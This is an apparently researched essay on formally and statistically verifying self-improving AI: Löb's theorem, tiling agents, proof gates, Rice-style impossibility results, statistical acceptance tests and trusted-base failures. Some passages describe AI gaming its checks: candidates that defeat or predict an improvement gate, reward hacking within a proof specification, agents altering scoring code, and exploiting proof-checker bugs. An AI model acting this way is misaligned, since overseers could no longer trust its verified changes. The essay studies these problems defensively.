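Let P be the statement "overwriting the file is safe". If version 1 could prove the second step of its argument for all actions, it could prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove P, so version 1 would have a valid proof that it may overwrite the file. But T also proves that overwriting the file isn't safe, so T would be inconsistent.

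Version 1 also fails if it tries to prove only that version 2 will never find a proof of P. Since T proves that P is false, a proof of P would make T inconsistent, so ruling one out amounts to proving that T is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Why Löb's theorem is true

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about T. First, if T proves a statement A, then T also proves □A, because it can check the proof. Second, T can prove this fact about itself, which gives □A → □□A. Third, T can prove that if it proves A → B and A, then it proves B.

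The proof also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as Gödel's did. L means "if T proves L, then P", so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. Assume that T proves □P → P. The argument then runs:

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. Because proofs combine, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. T also proves □L → □□L. With the previous step, this gives □L → □P.
4. By assumption, T proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
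5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it also proves □L. With step 4, this gives P.

Nothing in these steps depends on what P is about, so the argument works equally well for true and false statements.

A comment on *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, notes from a MIRI workshop, illustrates the danger more intuitively with an agent that hears a reliable prediction that it will soon take some action. If the agent is allowed to assume that it only takes safe actions, it can conclude that this one is safe and take it. The prediction comes true, but nobody has checked whether the action is safe, and the same reasoning would have justified any other action.

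Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) brought the problem to the attention of AI researchers in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design conflicts with Löb's theorem, and called this problem the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle remains when computing power is limited, because a version of the theorem also holds for systems with limited resources for writing proofs.

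This problem can affect even an agent that never builds a successor, because its future self also acts on proofs in T. According to the workshop notes, an agent with a strict enough safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself because it can't prove that it will be safe tomorrow.

An agent has a similar problem trusting its own past proofs. Suppose an agent running out of memory proves a difficult theorem P and writes P in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it proved P. This gives it only □P (P is provable), and it would need □P → P to conclude P, so it can't use the result without repeating the proof.

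### Giving successors a weaker logic

The simplest way round the obstacle is for each version to use a slightly stronger logic than its successor. Start with a system T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem forbids T₁ from proving that its own proofs are reliable, but not from proving that T₀'s are. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call this descending trust, and give the example of a sequence that starts at T₁₀₀:

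T₁₀₀ proves □₉₉P → P, T₉₉ proves □₉₈P → P, and so on,

where □₉₉P means that T₉₉ proves P.

In the operating-system example, version 1 would use T₁₀₀ and version 2 would use T₉₉. Version 1 can then complete its three-step argument and install version 2. After 100 changes, however, the system uses T₀ and can no longer approve a successor by this argument. If the system also applies the argument to its own later decisions, each decision may use up a level. At a thousand decisions a second, even a million levels would last less than 17 minutes.

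However, the designers could start much higher. A number with a hundred digits is easy to write down, and a system that started there would outlast any computer. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers similarly argued that adding such axioms repeatedly gives any finite depth and is an easier solution than those MIRI usually pursued. The lost strength would probably seldom matter, because proofs about ordinary software rarely need axioms of this kind. The remaining objection is that the system can't trust an exact copy of itself, which is a strange limitation for an agent that is supposed to reason well about other agents. That may be acceptable for a system that needs to survive a few thousand updates.

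### Chains of trust that never end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described endless sequences of systems in which each can trust the next. One of these, named Marcello's Waterfall in the workshop notes, avoids the Löbian obstacle but introduces a new problem.

Suppose an agent's goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. Today the agent can prove that tomorrow's version will act only in ways that achieve the goal. Waiting until tomorrow is therefore acceptable, so today's version doesn't press the button. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the next day's version. Each version has a proof that the button will be pressed eventually, but none ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

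The paradox affects goals that an agent can postpone. A prohibition such as "never overwrite this file" is different because any violation happens at a particular time, and the version running then is responsible for it. The paradox is therefore less of a concern for someone who only wants to forbid certain actions than for someone who wants an agent to get something done.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a dilemma in which the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. Some later designs avoid both problems. One of them, a modified waterfall mentioned in the workshop notes, still requires the agent to change itself at every step so that its earlier versions can still trust it. Such an agent might rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

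Parametric polymorphism, later called model polymorphism, avoids that by leaving the level of trust as a variable. Kumar and Fallenstein write the principle as

T_κ₊₁ proves: for every n, if T_κ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Here φ(n) might be the statement that the agent's nth action is safe, and κ is the level of trust. Under descending trust, version 1's code would refer to T₁₀₀ and version 2's to T₉₉. Under model polymorphism, every version can have the same code, because each proves its claims for an unspecified κ. κ is still interpreted as a lower level for each successive version, so Löb's theorem isn't violated, but the code contains no counter that will reach zero.

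Model polymorphism also has a drawback. According to the workshop notes, an agent that uses it can trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. If the copy has already spent a week on the same decision and settled on an action, the agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but it still has to redo the week's work before it can take the same action.

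### An implementation in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented these ideas in a real proof assistant. They used a complete description of higher-order logic (HOL) written in HOL itself, which gave them two copies of the logic. The proof assistant uses the outer copy, which describes the inner copy as a mathematical object. They wanted to be able to infer "P" from "the inner logic proves P".

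They did this by building on earlier work by Kumar and others, which had shown that anything provable in the inner logic is true in every model of it. A model assigns meanings to the logic's symbols. Fallenstein and Kumar constructed a model in which statements mean the same as they do outside. For example, given an expression such as "the number after x", their software proves that the inner version refers to the counterpart of the same number. If the inner logic proves P, then P is true in this model, and because the meanings match, P is also true outside.

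By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't do this without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it contain a model of ordinary set theory. Set theorists often study this assumption, but the usual axioms can't prove it if they are consistent. The assumption is available only in the outer logic, so the inner logic can't use it to do the same. Each further level of trust needs another, larger cardinal, and model polymorphism needs an infinite hierarchy of them.

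Building the system also exposed practical difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important arose because HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object, so that "list" can mean a list of numbers or a list of lists. The model had to give each of these uses its own separate meaning.

An outside expert who reviewed the work for Open Philanthropy believed it was the first system to support arbitrarily many levels of such reasoning in a general-purpose proof assistant. But the reviewer noted that nobody had yet used it to verify a program that updates itself. The system also lacked a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such a program would need.

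Kumar and Fallenstein then tried an example in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. Each agent had two parts. An untrusted "suggester" proposed a command, along with a proof that the command was no worse than a safe default. A small "verifier" checked the proof and carried out the default if the check failed. They wanted one such agent to replace itself with another that was provably safe.

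By 2017 they had described Botworld formally and partially proved that the design was correct. They estimated that finishing would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into their tools. The work is slow partly because the suggester's proof has to refer to a copy of Botworld, a utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, all defined within the inner logic. The time their software needed grew faster than the number of definitions. Language models that write formal proofs could probably reduce the effort considerably today, but Botworld is far simpler than the environment of any useful AI system.

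### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own logic, but an agent may not need a proof. It could believe with 99.9% probability that T proves only true statements. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

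A small doubt about whether T is sound doesn't grow over many versions, because they all share the same T. If T is sound, it is sound for all of them. Errors do accumulate when each change rests on separate evidence, such as a new set of tests, even if each set is very reliable.

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which simulated traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a statement is true, and the price of a share serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the system assigns high probability to the claim that no proof of a given length will derive a contradiction from its axioms,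 well before it could check all those proofs. It also comes to treat its own future estimates as reliable on average.

However, these guarantees are about the long run. They don't establish when the probabilities become trustworthy, whereas someone deciding whether to accept the next change needs an assurance about that change. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Using probabilities doesn't automatically remove the procrastination paradox either. According to the workshop notes, an earlier scheme by Paul Christiano, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, suffers from a version of it.

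Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One expected AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics and to use logic only where it helps. Another thought people would probably have to establish the reliability of such systems through experience. Fallenstein and Soares agreed that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs, but they considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning and hoped that what they learned from it would apply to real agents.

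AI has since developed mostly as the reviewers expected. Language models aren't theorem provers, even when they write proofs, and an agent like AIDE² can rewrite its code without first proving a theorem about its own reliability. But designers who add a proof gate bring formal proof back into the system, so they need to know whether the obstacle applies to the gate.

### Why a fixed checker avoids the obstacle

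Milawa replaces its checker with one that can approve further replacements, which looks like exactly what Löb's theorem forbids. The difference lies in what it has to prove. Let N(P) mean that the new checker accepts a proof of P. The fidelity claim and the step that version 1 of the operating system needed are then

N(P) → □P and □P → P.

The fidelity claim relates the new checker to the old one, and a user can prove it by analysing the new checker's code. This doesn't require the logic to prove that its own theorems are true. People who rely on Milawa still need a reason to believe that those theorems are true, and Davis and Myreen's proof in HOL4 provides one from outside Milawa's logic.

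The same difference explains why Milawa can reuse old results while the agent with the notebook can't. Milawa keeps a list of accepted theorems, and its code lets later proofs cite them. This is safe because anyone could replace a citation with the original proof. The agent with the notebook gets stuck because it may act only on what it can prove, and it tries to prove that its records are reliable. A programmer could instead have given it a fixed rule for using them.

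A verified compiler avoids the obstacle even more simply. Its correctness theorem is about programs and their behaviour, and no version of the compiler has behaviour that depends on searching for proofs about its own safety.

Designers can apply this to a proof gate by keeping the gate outside the system that changes. In the operating-system example, they could place a small checker between the operating system and the disk. Every version would have to submit a proof to the checker before writing anything. Version 1 then needs to prove only that version 2 can't bypass or alter the checker, which is a fact about code. It doesn't need to prove that version 2's proofs are reliable, because the checker will examine each one. The designers, who believe that T is sound, can conclude that the file is safe under every version.

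For a single file, an even simpler checker could block all writes to it. Proofs become useful when no simple test can separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

This arrangement limits what the system can improve. The designers could allow a faster checker, as Milawa does, if it comes with a proof that it accepts nothing the old one couldn't. But the system can't adopt a logic that proves more, even if that logic is sound and a useful change depends on it. Every change, or every risky action, must also wait for the check. And the obstacle returns if the property to be proved depends on the successor's judgement. This happens in a Gödel machine, where the value of a rewrite depends on which rewrites the machine will later accept. A fixed checker works best for a property that people can state without referring to the judgement of future versions.

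### Inheriting the faults of a specification

The induction works whether the specification is good or bad. If Bₙ is the set of behaviours that version n can produce, and S is again the set that the specification allows, the induction shows that Bₙ ⊆ S for every n. But if S includes unintended behaviours, a later version may produce some that earlier versions didn't.

A verified compiler is a simple example. Given the sorting program that returns an empty list, it will produce machine code that returns an empty list. After ten rounds of improvement, that code may be very efficient, but it will still return an empty list. This is correct for a compiler, whose job is to preserve the program's behaviour, including its mistakes.

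In a self-improving system, selection can make things worse over time. Suppose the specification for the operating system requires that the contents of the protected file never change, and the gate selects the fastest proved version. Version 7 encrypts the file before the protection takes effect. Version 8 frees memory by discarding the encryption key. The encrypted file is unchanged, so the proof for version 8 is valid, but nobody can read the file any more. If version 8 is slightly faster, the gate will select it. This is reward hacking within the limits of the proof, and every later version can inherit the damage while still meeting the specification.

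Kumar and Fallenstein acknowledged this limitation. They wrote that proofs for AI were premature because it was still unclear what the specifications should be, and they listed better specifications among the field's main needs. Solving the Löbian obstacle would not provide those specifications.

How easily designers can correct a faulty specification depends on the fault. If the old specification was too weak, they can add the missing condition, for example that the owner must be able to read the file. Any version that meets the new specification also meets the old one, so the existing gate can accept it. But if the old specification was too strong, the gate may block the correction. For example, if the gate requires a proof that the file's contents will never change and the owner later decides that the file needs updating, no version that allows the update can pass.

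The designers therefore need a way to replace the specification without proving that the change satisfies the old one. The induction doesn't cover such a replacement, so they have to establish the guarantee again under the new specification. They also have to keep the system from using the same mechanism to weaken its own specification.

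## What an automatic gate can and cannot decide

A fixed checker can protect a guarantee through any number of versions, but it may also reject good changes, including corrections to its own specification. An ideal gate would be complete and sound, accepting every real improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can do this for all programs if it must always reach a decision. This holds whether the gate is a proof checker, a test suite or an AI reviewer.

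### A candidate that contradicts the gate

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program. The program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 when run on the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever. A change is an improvement if the new program scores 1 and the old one scores 0. The gate receives the code of both programs and must always halt with a decision.

Suppose someone claims to have a gate that is both sound and complete. Let the current program be one that outputs 0, so its score is 0. We can then write a candidate that does the following:

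1. Run the gate on the current program and this candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Because the gate always halts, one of these cases must occur, so the gate can't be both sound and complete.

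The candidate needs a copy of its own code to give to the gate. It can have one for the same reason that a Gödel machine can contain its own description. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such a program exists.

For example, suppose a gate runs each candidate for a million steps and accepts it only if it outputs 1 in that time. The candidate above begins by running this gate, which begins by running the candidate for a million steps. The candidate therefore can't finish within a million steps, and the gate rejects it. The candidate then outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. A gate that accepted unfinished candidates would instead accept one that isn't an improvement.

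The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues formalised this theorem and their next two in Lean.

The result is close to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no procedure that always halts can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do. So there can be no universal bug detector. *Rice's Theorem*, an explanatory page on the Alignment Forum, notes that the theorem concerns what programs compute, not how they run. For example, we can tell whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps.

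Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate judging one change at a time, their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof also constructs a candidate change that runs the gate and uses its decision to defeat it, which is an extreme form of reward hacking. A real proposer is unlikely to run the gate inside its proposals, but it may learn to predict what the gate will accept.

### Search, chance, secrecy and human judgement

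Moser and colleagues proved that no procedure can always find an improvement when the list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. This limit applies even if a system doesn't need to judge every candidate correctly. Suppose the first proposal is a program that computes which proposal the search will choose, then outputs 0 if the search chooses the first proposal and 1 if not. Every other proposal is a copy of the current program. If the search chooses the first proposal, that proposal is not an improvement. If the search chooses another proposal or none at all, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

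Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any input. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a gate that is never wrong, which the first theorem rules out.

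Keeping the gate's code secret makes the contradictory candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer can learn about the gate from the changes it accepts and rejects. Storing the gate's earlier decisions doesn't solve the problem either, because the gate is in some particular state each time it decides, and for each state there is a candidate that defeats the gate.

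The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they don't apply to human judgement. This doesn't show that people can judge improvements reliably. If a program could predict every decision a reviewer makes, a candidate could use those predictions in place of the gate's decisions, and the same argument would apply to the reviewer.

However, people may be able to tell that a program is good even when the gate can't approve it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers an AI system that verifies programs, and a program that behaves well unless the AI approves it. People who trust the AI never to approve a bad program can work out that it won't approve this one, and therefore that the program is good. The AI can't give the same answer, because its approval would make the program behave badly.

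### Staying sound by missing improvements

A proof gate avoids the contradiction because it can reject good changes that lack a proof, and it must reject infinitely many of them. It always halts because it only has to check the proof it receives, and it is sound if its axioms are true.

To see why, suppose every program that obeys the earlier rule against overwriting a certain file had a proof of this that the gate would accept. We could then decide whether any given program ever overwrites the file by running it while going through all possible proofs in order. Eventually, either the program would overwrite the file or we would find a proof that it never does.

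That would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. We could take any program that doesn't touch the file and add an instruction at the end to overwrite it. The new program overwrites the file exactly when the original halts. So some safe programs have no acceptable proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because we could handle any finite number with a list of exceptions.

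Moser and colleagues make a similar argument about improvements. To prove that a change is an improvement under their score, one also has to prove that the current program scores 0. That may require proving that the program runs forever, and no proof system can prove this for every program that never halts.

For example, a proof gate might reject a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and overwrites the file if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but the gate can't accept it until someone proves the conjecture. Few people would want this program, and anyone who did could delete the instruction to overwrite the file. We therefore can't infer much from the theorem about how often a proof gate would reject a useful change. More often, the gate would probably reject a useful change because nobody found a proof in time, even though one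 exists.

### Settling for a bounded score

The other way around this problem is to have the gate decide something easier. Designers can set a time limit for each run and a maximum number of proposals per round. A program's bounded score counts only what it achieves within the time limit, so the gate can run every proposal up to that limit and choose one with a higher bounded score than the current version. Generating each proposal also needs a time limit, since the generator might run forever.

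This procedure always halts, and it is sound and complete for the bounded score. The contradictory candidate is no longer a problem. It would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit because it runs whole candidates up to that limit. The candidate would time out and score 0, so the gate would correctly reject it. The limits can change from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

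Moser and colleagues show that exact scoring is possible for an agent that interacts with an environment if the environment has finitely many observations and known probabilities, among other conditions. But the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten possible observations at each step, there could be 10²⁰ different histories after 20 steps.

### Drift without an adversary

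A gate can make no errors as measured by the bounded score and still accept a series of changes that makes the system worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a family of examples, one of which has six tasks and three updates. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually gets right, while the bounded score counts only those it gets right within the time limit.

| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
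|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The original program solves every task but always misses the deadline. Each update makes the program solve one more task in time but stop solving another. The bounded score still rises by 1 each time, because the dropped task was already timing out and didn't count.

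This drift can happen without an adversary. None of these programs inspects the gate or depends on its decision, and an honest programmer trying to raise a benchmark score could make the same trades. The gate also makes no mistake by its own standard. The example shows that such drift is possible, but not how common it is.

Moser and colleagues recommend using a short time limit for each round and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. If the slow tasks finish just after the deadline, the original scores 6 and the first update scores 5 when the limit is doubled. The designers can go back to the original if they kept it. If they ran this check only after every third update, the system would have lost three tasks by the first check.

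Running the six tasks with a longer time limit reveals losses that take more time to appear, but not damage to something that none of the tasks covers. It is also unknown how fast a system could drift if its proposals adapted to the re-evaluation schedule.

### Spreading an error budget over many changes

Measuring even the bounded score exactly is usually impractical, so designers test each change on a sample of tasks. A useless change may pass by luck, and over many rounds it becomes likely that at least one will.

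The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues keeps this risk down by making the tests progressively stricter. If δ is the total error budget, the kth test may wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most

δ / [k(k + 1)].

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel when we add up the shares, and the first n tests use δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is always less than δ. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the chances of the individual mistakes, so it also stays below δ, however many changes the system tries. Each test uses its share of the budget even if the change is rejected.

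Wu and colleagues used this gate in a short run with an image classifier. They compared each candidate with the current version on 25,000 randomly drawn images. In the first test, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the current version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it alone was right on 401 draws and the current version alone on 405, so the gate rejected it.

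The stricter tests also reject more real improvements. In one calculation, a test with at most 512 observations and a 5% error limit has a 28.7% chance of accepting a certain small improvement. If the 5% limit instead covers the whole run, the tenth test's limit is about 0.045%, and the chance falls to 4.6%.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows how many safe changes a gate may have to reject to keep out unsafe ones. Suppose a gate rates each change for safety. The ratings of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of the same width, and the average safe change rates one standard deviation higher. To accept at most one in a million unsafe changes, the gate must set its cutoff so high that it accepts only about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 in a million for a gate that uses proofs.

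That comparison favors proofs because it effectively assumes that the gate can prove half of all safe changes safe. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), acknowledges that its verifier guarantees safety only within a stated domain. A statistical gate can also do better by collecting more evidence about each change, which in effect moves the two curves further apart. Wu and colleagues make this point about a similar limit on their own method.

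Another option is to tolerate some mistakes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that are bad, instead of the chance of accepting any bad change. After nine accepted changes, a test with a 5% error limit uses only half a percentage point of the overall limit, because a mistake would be one of ten accepted changes. In the paper's experiments, a gate that kept every change with a higher validation score accepted inferior changes 45.59% of the time, compared with 2.78% for the paper's own gate.

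This is a good trade if mistakes are small and reversible, but a proportion doesn't measure how bad the worst mistake is. The guarantee also ignores losses smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one point, 20 changes could each lose almost a point without any counting as an error. In the experiments, however, the system's largest drop averaged only 0.047 points.

A gate can also certify improvements only up to a certain level of performance. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that requires gains on failed tasks to outweigh possible losses on tasks the agent already does well. As the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains become too small to outweigh those possible losses and measurement error. Better evidence about a candidate's actual losses raises this limit but requires more testing.

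All these guarantees are about the measured score. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that decides which candidate to keep after reading only part of a table of scores, 19.4% of it on average in one set of experiments, and states that the guarantee covers only what the full table would show. Given enough data, any of these statistical gates could accept all three updates in the six-task example, because each update raises the bounded score.

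### Does undecidability rule out verifiably safe AI?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from these limits, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no AI system can be both fully general and verifiably safe. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, and a fully general AI could run any program. Real computers are finite, so a verifier could in principle check any one system exhaustively. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) implies that no procedure can decide for every safety property whether it holds in all finite systems.

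Gumbau Mezquita then extends the argument to self-improvement. For certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every program whether its next change will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing its behaviour. Adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor.

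Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can likewise write programs that are easier to verify, and they could design an AI not to run arbitrary subprograms.

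*Design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler example. A program for adding *a* and *b* first runs some other program for *a* steps, and gives the wrong answer if that other program has halted by then. It may be impossible to find out whether the adding program is correct for all numbers, but a calculator doesn't need to run another program in order to add.

A proof gate can reject any change it can't settle, so it doesn't need a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, which is what Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out. Milawa kept its guarantee through every change of proof checker, so it is a counterexample to the claim that a lasting certificate requires a system to stop changing.

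Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that halts can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so a system could behave well in that part and badly elsewhere. This is a problem for tests. If designers add one test per round, each version could pass every test so far and fail every later one. But a proof can cover every input without checking each one, as the induction for the sorting program showed.

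Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem about self-modification need not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. Designers could also require a proof before each action, although this would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. Gumbau Mezquita's remaining claim, that a system restricted this way is no longer general, is largely a matter of definition, because the argument defines general AI as capable of unrestricted self-modification. CSER's researchers argue that an AI could surpass people at everything they routinely do without running arbitrary programs. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is sceptical of alignment as a whole but agrees that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

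*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building systems from parts and operations already proved safe. It also describes a way to make any model that always halts meet a written criterion without verifying the model itself. A separate program checks each output against the criterion and replaces any that fails with a default that passes. This works in theory, but someone still has to write a program that can tell which outputs are safe, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

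CSER's researchers acknowledge that a program can be too complex to predict in practice even when predicting it is logically possible. This is a more serious obstacle for present-day AI than Rice's theorem. A programmer can write a compiler or a file checker with a proof in mind, but large language models are usually trained to perform well, not to have weights that anyone could prove something about.

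## What every proof takes for granted

A proof about a program, even a small file checker, is a proof about a mathematical description of that program. Its conclusion holds for the program on the disk only if the whole trusted base is correct, including the specification, the hardware and usually a compiler. Each part can fail in its own way, and a self-improving system may be able to change some of them.

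### The specification and the model

A faulty specification leads to a valid proof of the wrong thing, as with the cowbell program. Careful readers can catch many such faults if the specification is short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, as a mathematician who knows Lean would soon notice.

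Review is much harder when a statement depends on many definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and an AI system has proved it in Lean. To be sure what the system proved, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The code can also omit the expected theorem. Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that left out the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that the code included it.

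The next layer is the model, which describes what each instruction of a language or processor does. If the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the program when it runs on a real machine. A proof about source code needs a model of the programming language and assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. A proof about the compiled program, or binary, needs a model of the processor and the operating system, but it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, because it covers whatever the compiler produced.

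Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues for working with binaries because the model is simpler and covers programs in many languages. That model can still be hard to work with. On x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers, the standard routine for comparing two pieces of text took 316 instructions with 45 jumps. The version in a simpler library on RISC-V, an open processor design, needed only 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Leip's team proved a property of complete runs of an x86 program, but the proof applies only if the processor is the exact one in their test machine, the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program.

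Developers can test the mathematical model behind a proof by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to look for failures. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for proofs about small programs that run inside the core of an operating system. Its developers proved Keel sound using a mathematical model of C, then ran the compiled version on about 64 million altered inputs. It never crashed, hung or leaked memory. This fuzzing tests whether the real compiler and memory match the model, though it adds nothing to the proof itself.

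### The proof checker as a target

A bug in the proof checker can be worse than one in the specification. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so a single bug that let the checker accept a contradiction could get any change past a proof gate.

Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs and have no reason to build a proof on one. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted would benefit from exploiting them, especially if the statement it has to prove is difficult or false. Strong AI models are also good at finding bugs.

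In July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but it was accepted by both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but the disproof had passed a week-old version. Lean's developers fixed Lean's bug an hour after receiving a detailed report.

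Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* that this kind of cheating is so far a theoretical concern. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But agents have altered scoring code and removed a detector's markers without being told to, so it would be unwise to assume that they won't try to exploit proof checkers.

People disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for using a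 second checker if it is up to date and really independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

Paulson prefers a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complex features such as nested data structures. Other proof assistants derive these features from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't introduce a contradiction. Developers can also verify the checker. Candle is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, and Lean now has a verified checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Con-leche comes with a proof that, if set theory is consistent, everything the checker accepts has a consistent interpretation in set theory. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians and programmers used con-leche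 to check it.

Con-leche could still go wrong because of a bug in the compiler or runtime. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) describes how Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the Rust programming language and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers and runtimes, so a false proof is unlikely to get past both.

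A correct checker doesn't help if a system submits a proof of a different theorem. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, takes a file stating the theorem people want proved. It checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The public version also runs nanoda by default. Like the audit of Ma and colleagues, comparator stops the prover from changing the theorem, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one.

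### A backdoor in the compiler

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this risk for zkVMs, which prove that a compiled program ran correctly. If the compiler makes a mistake, the proof is about a different program from the one the developer wrote.

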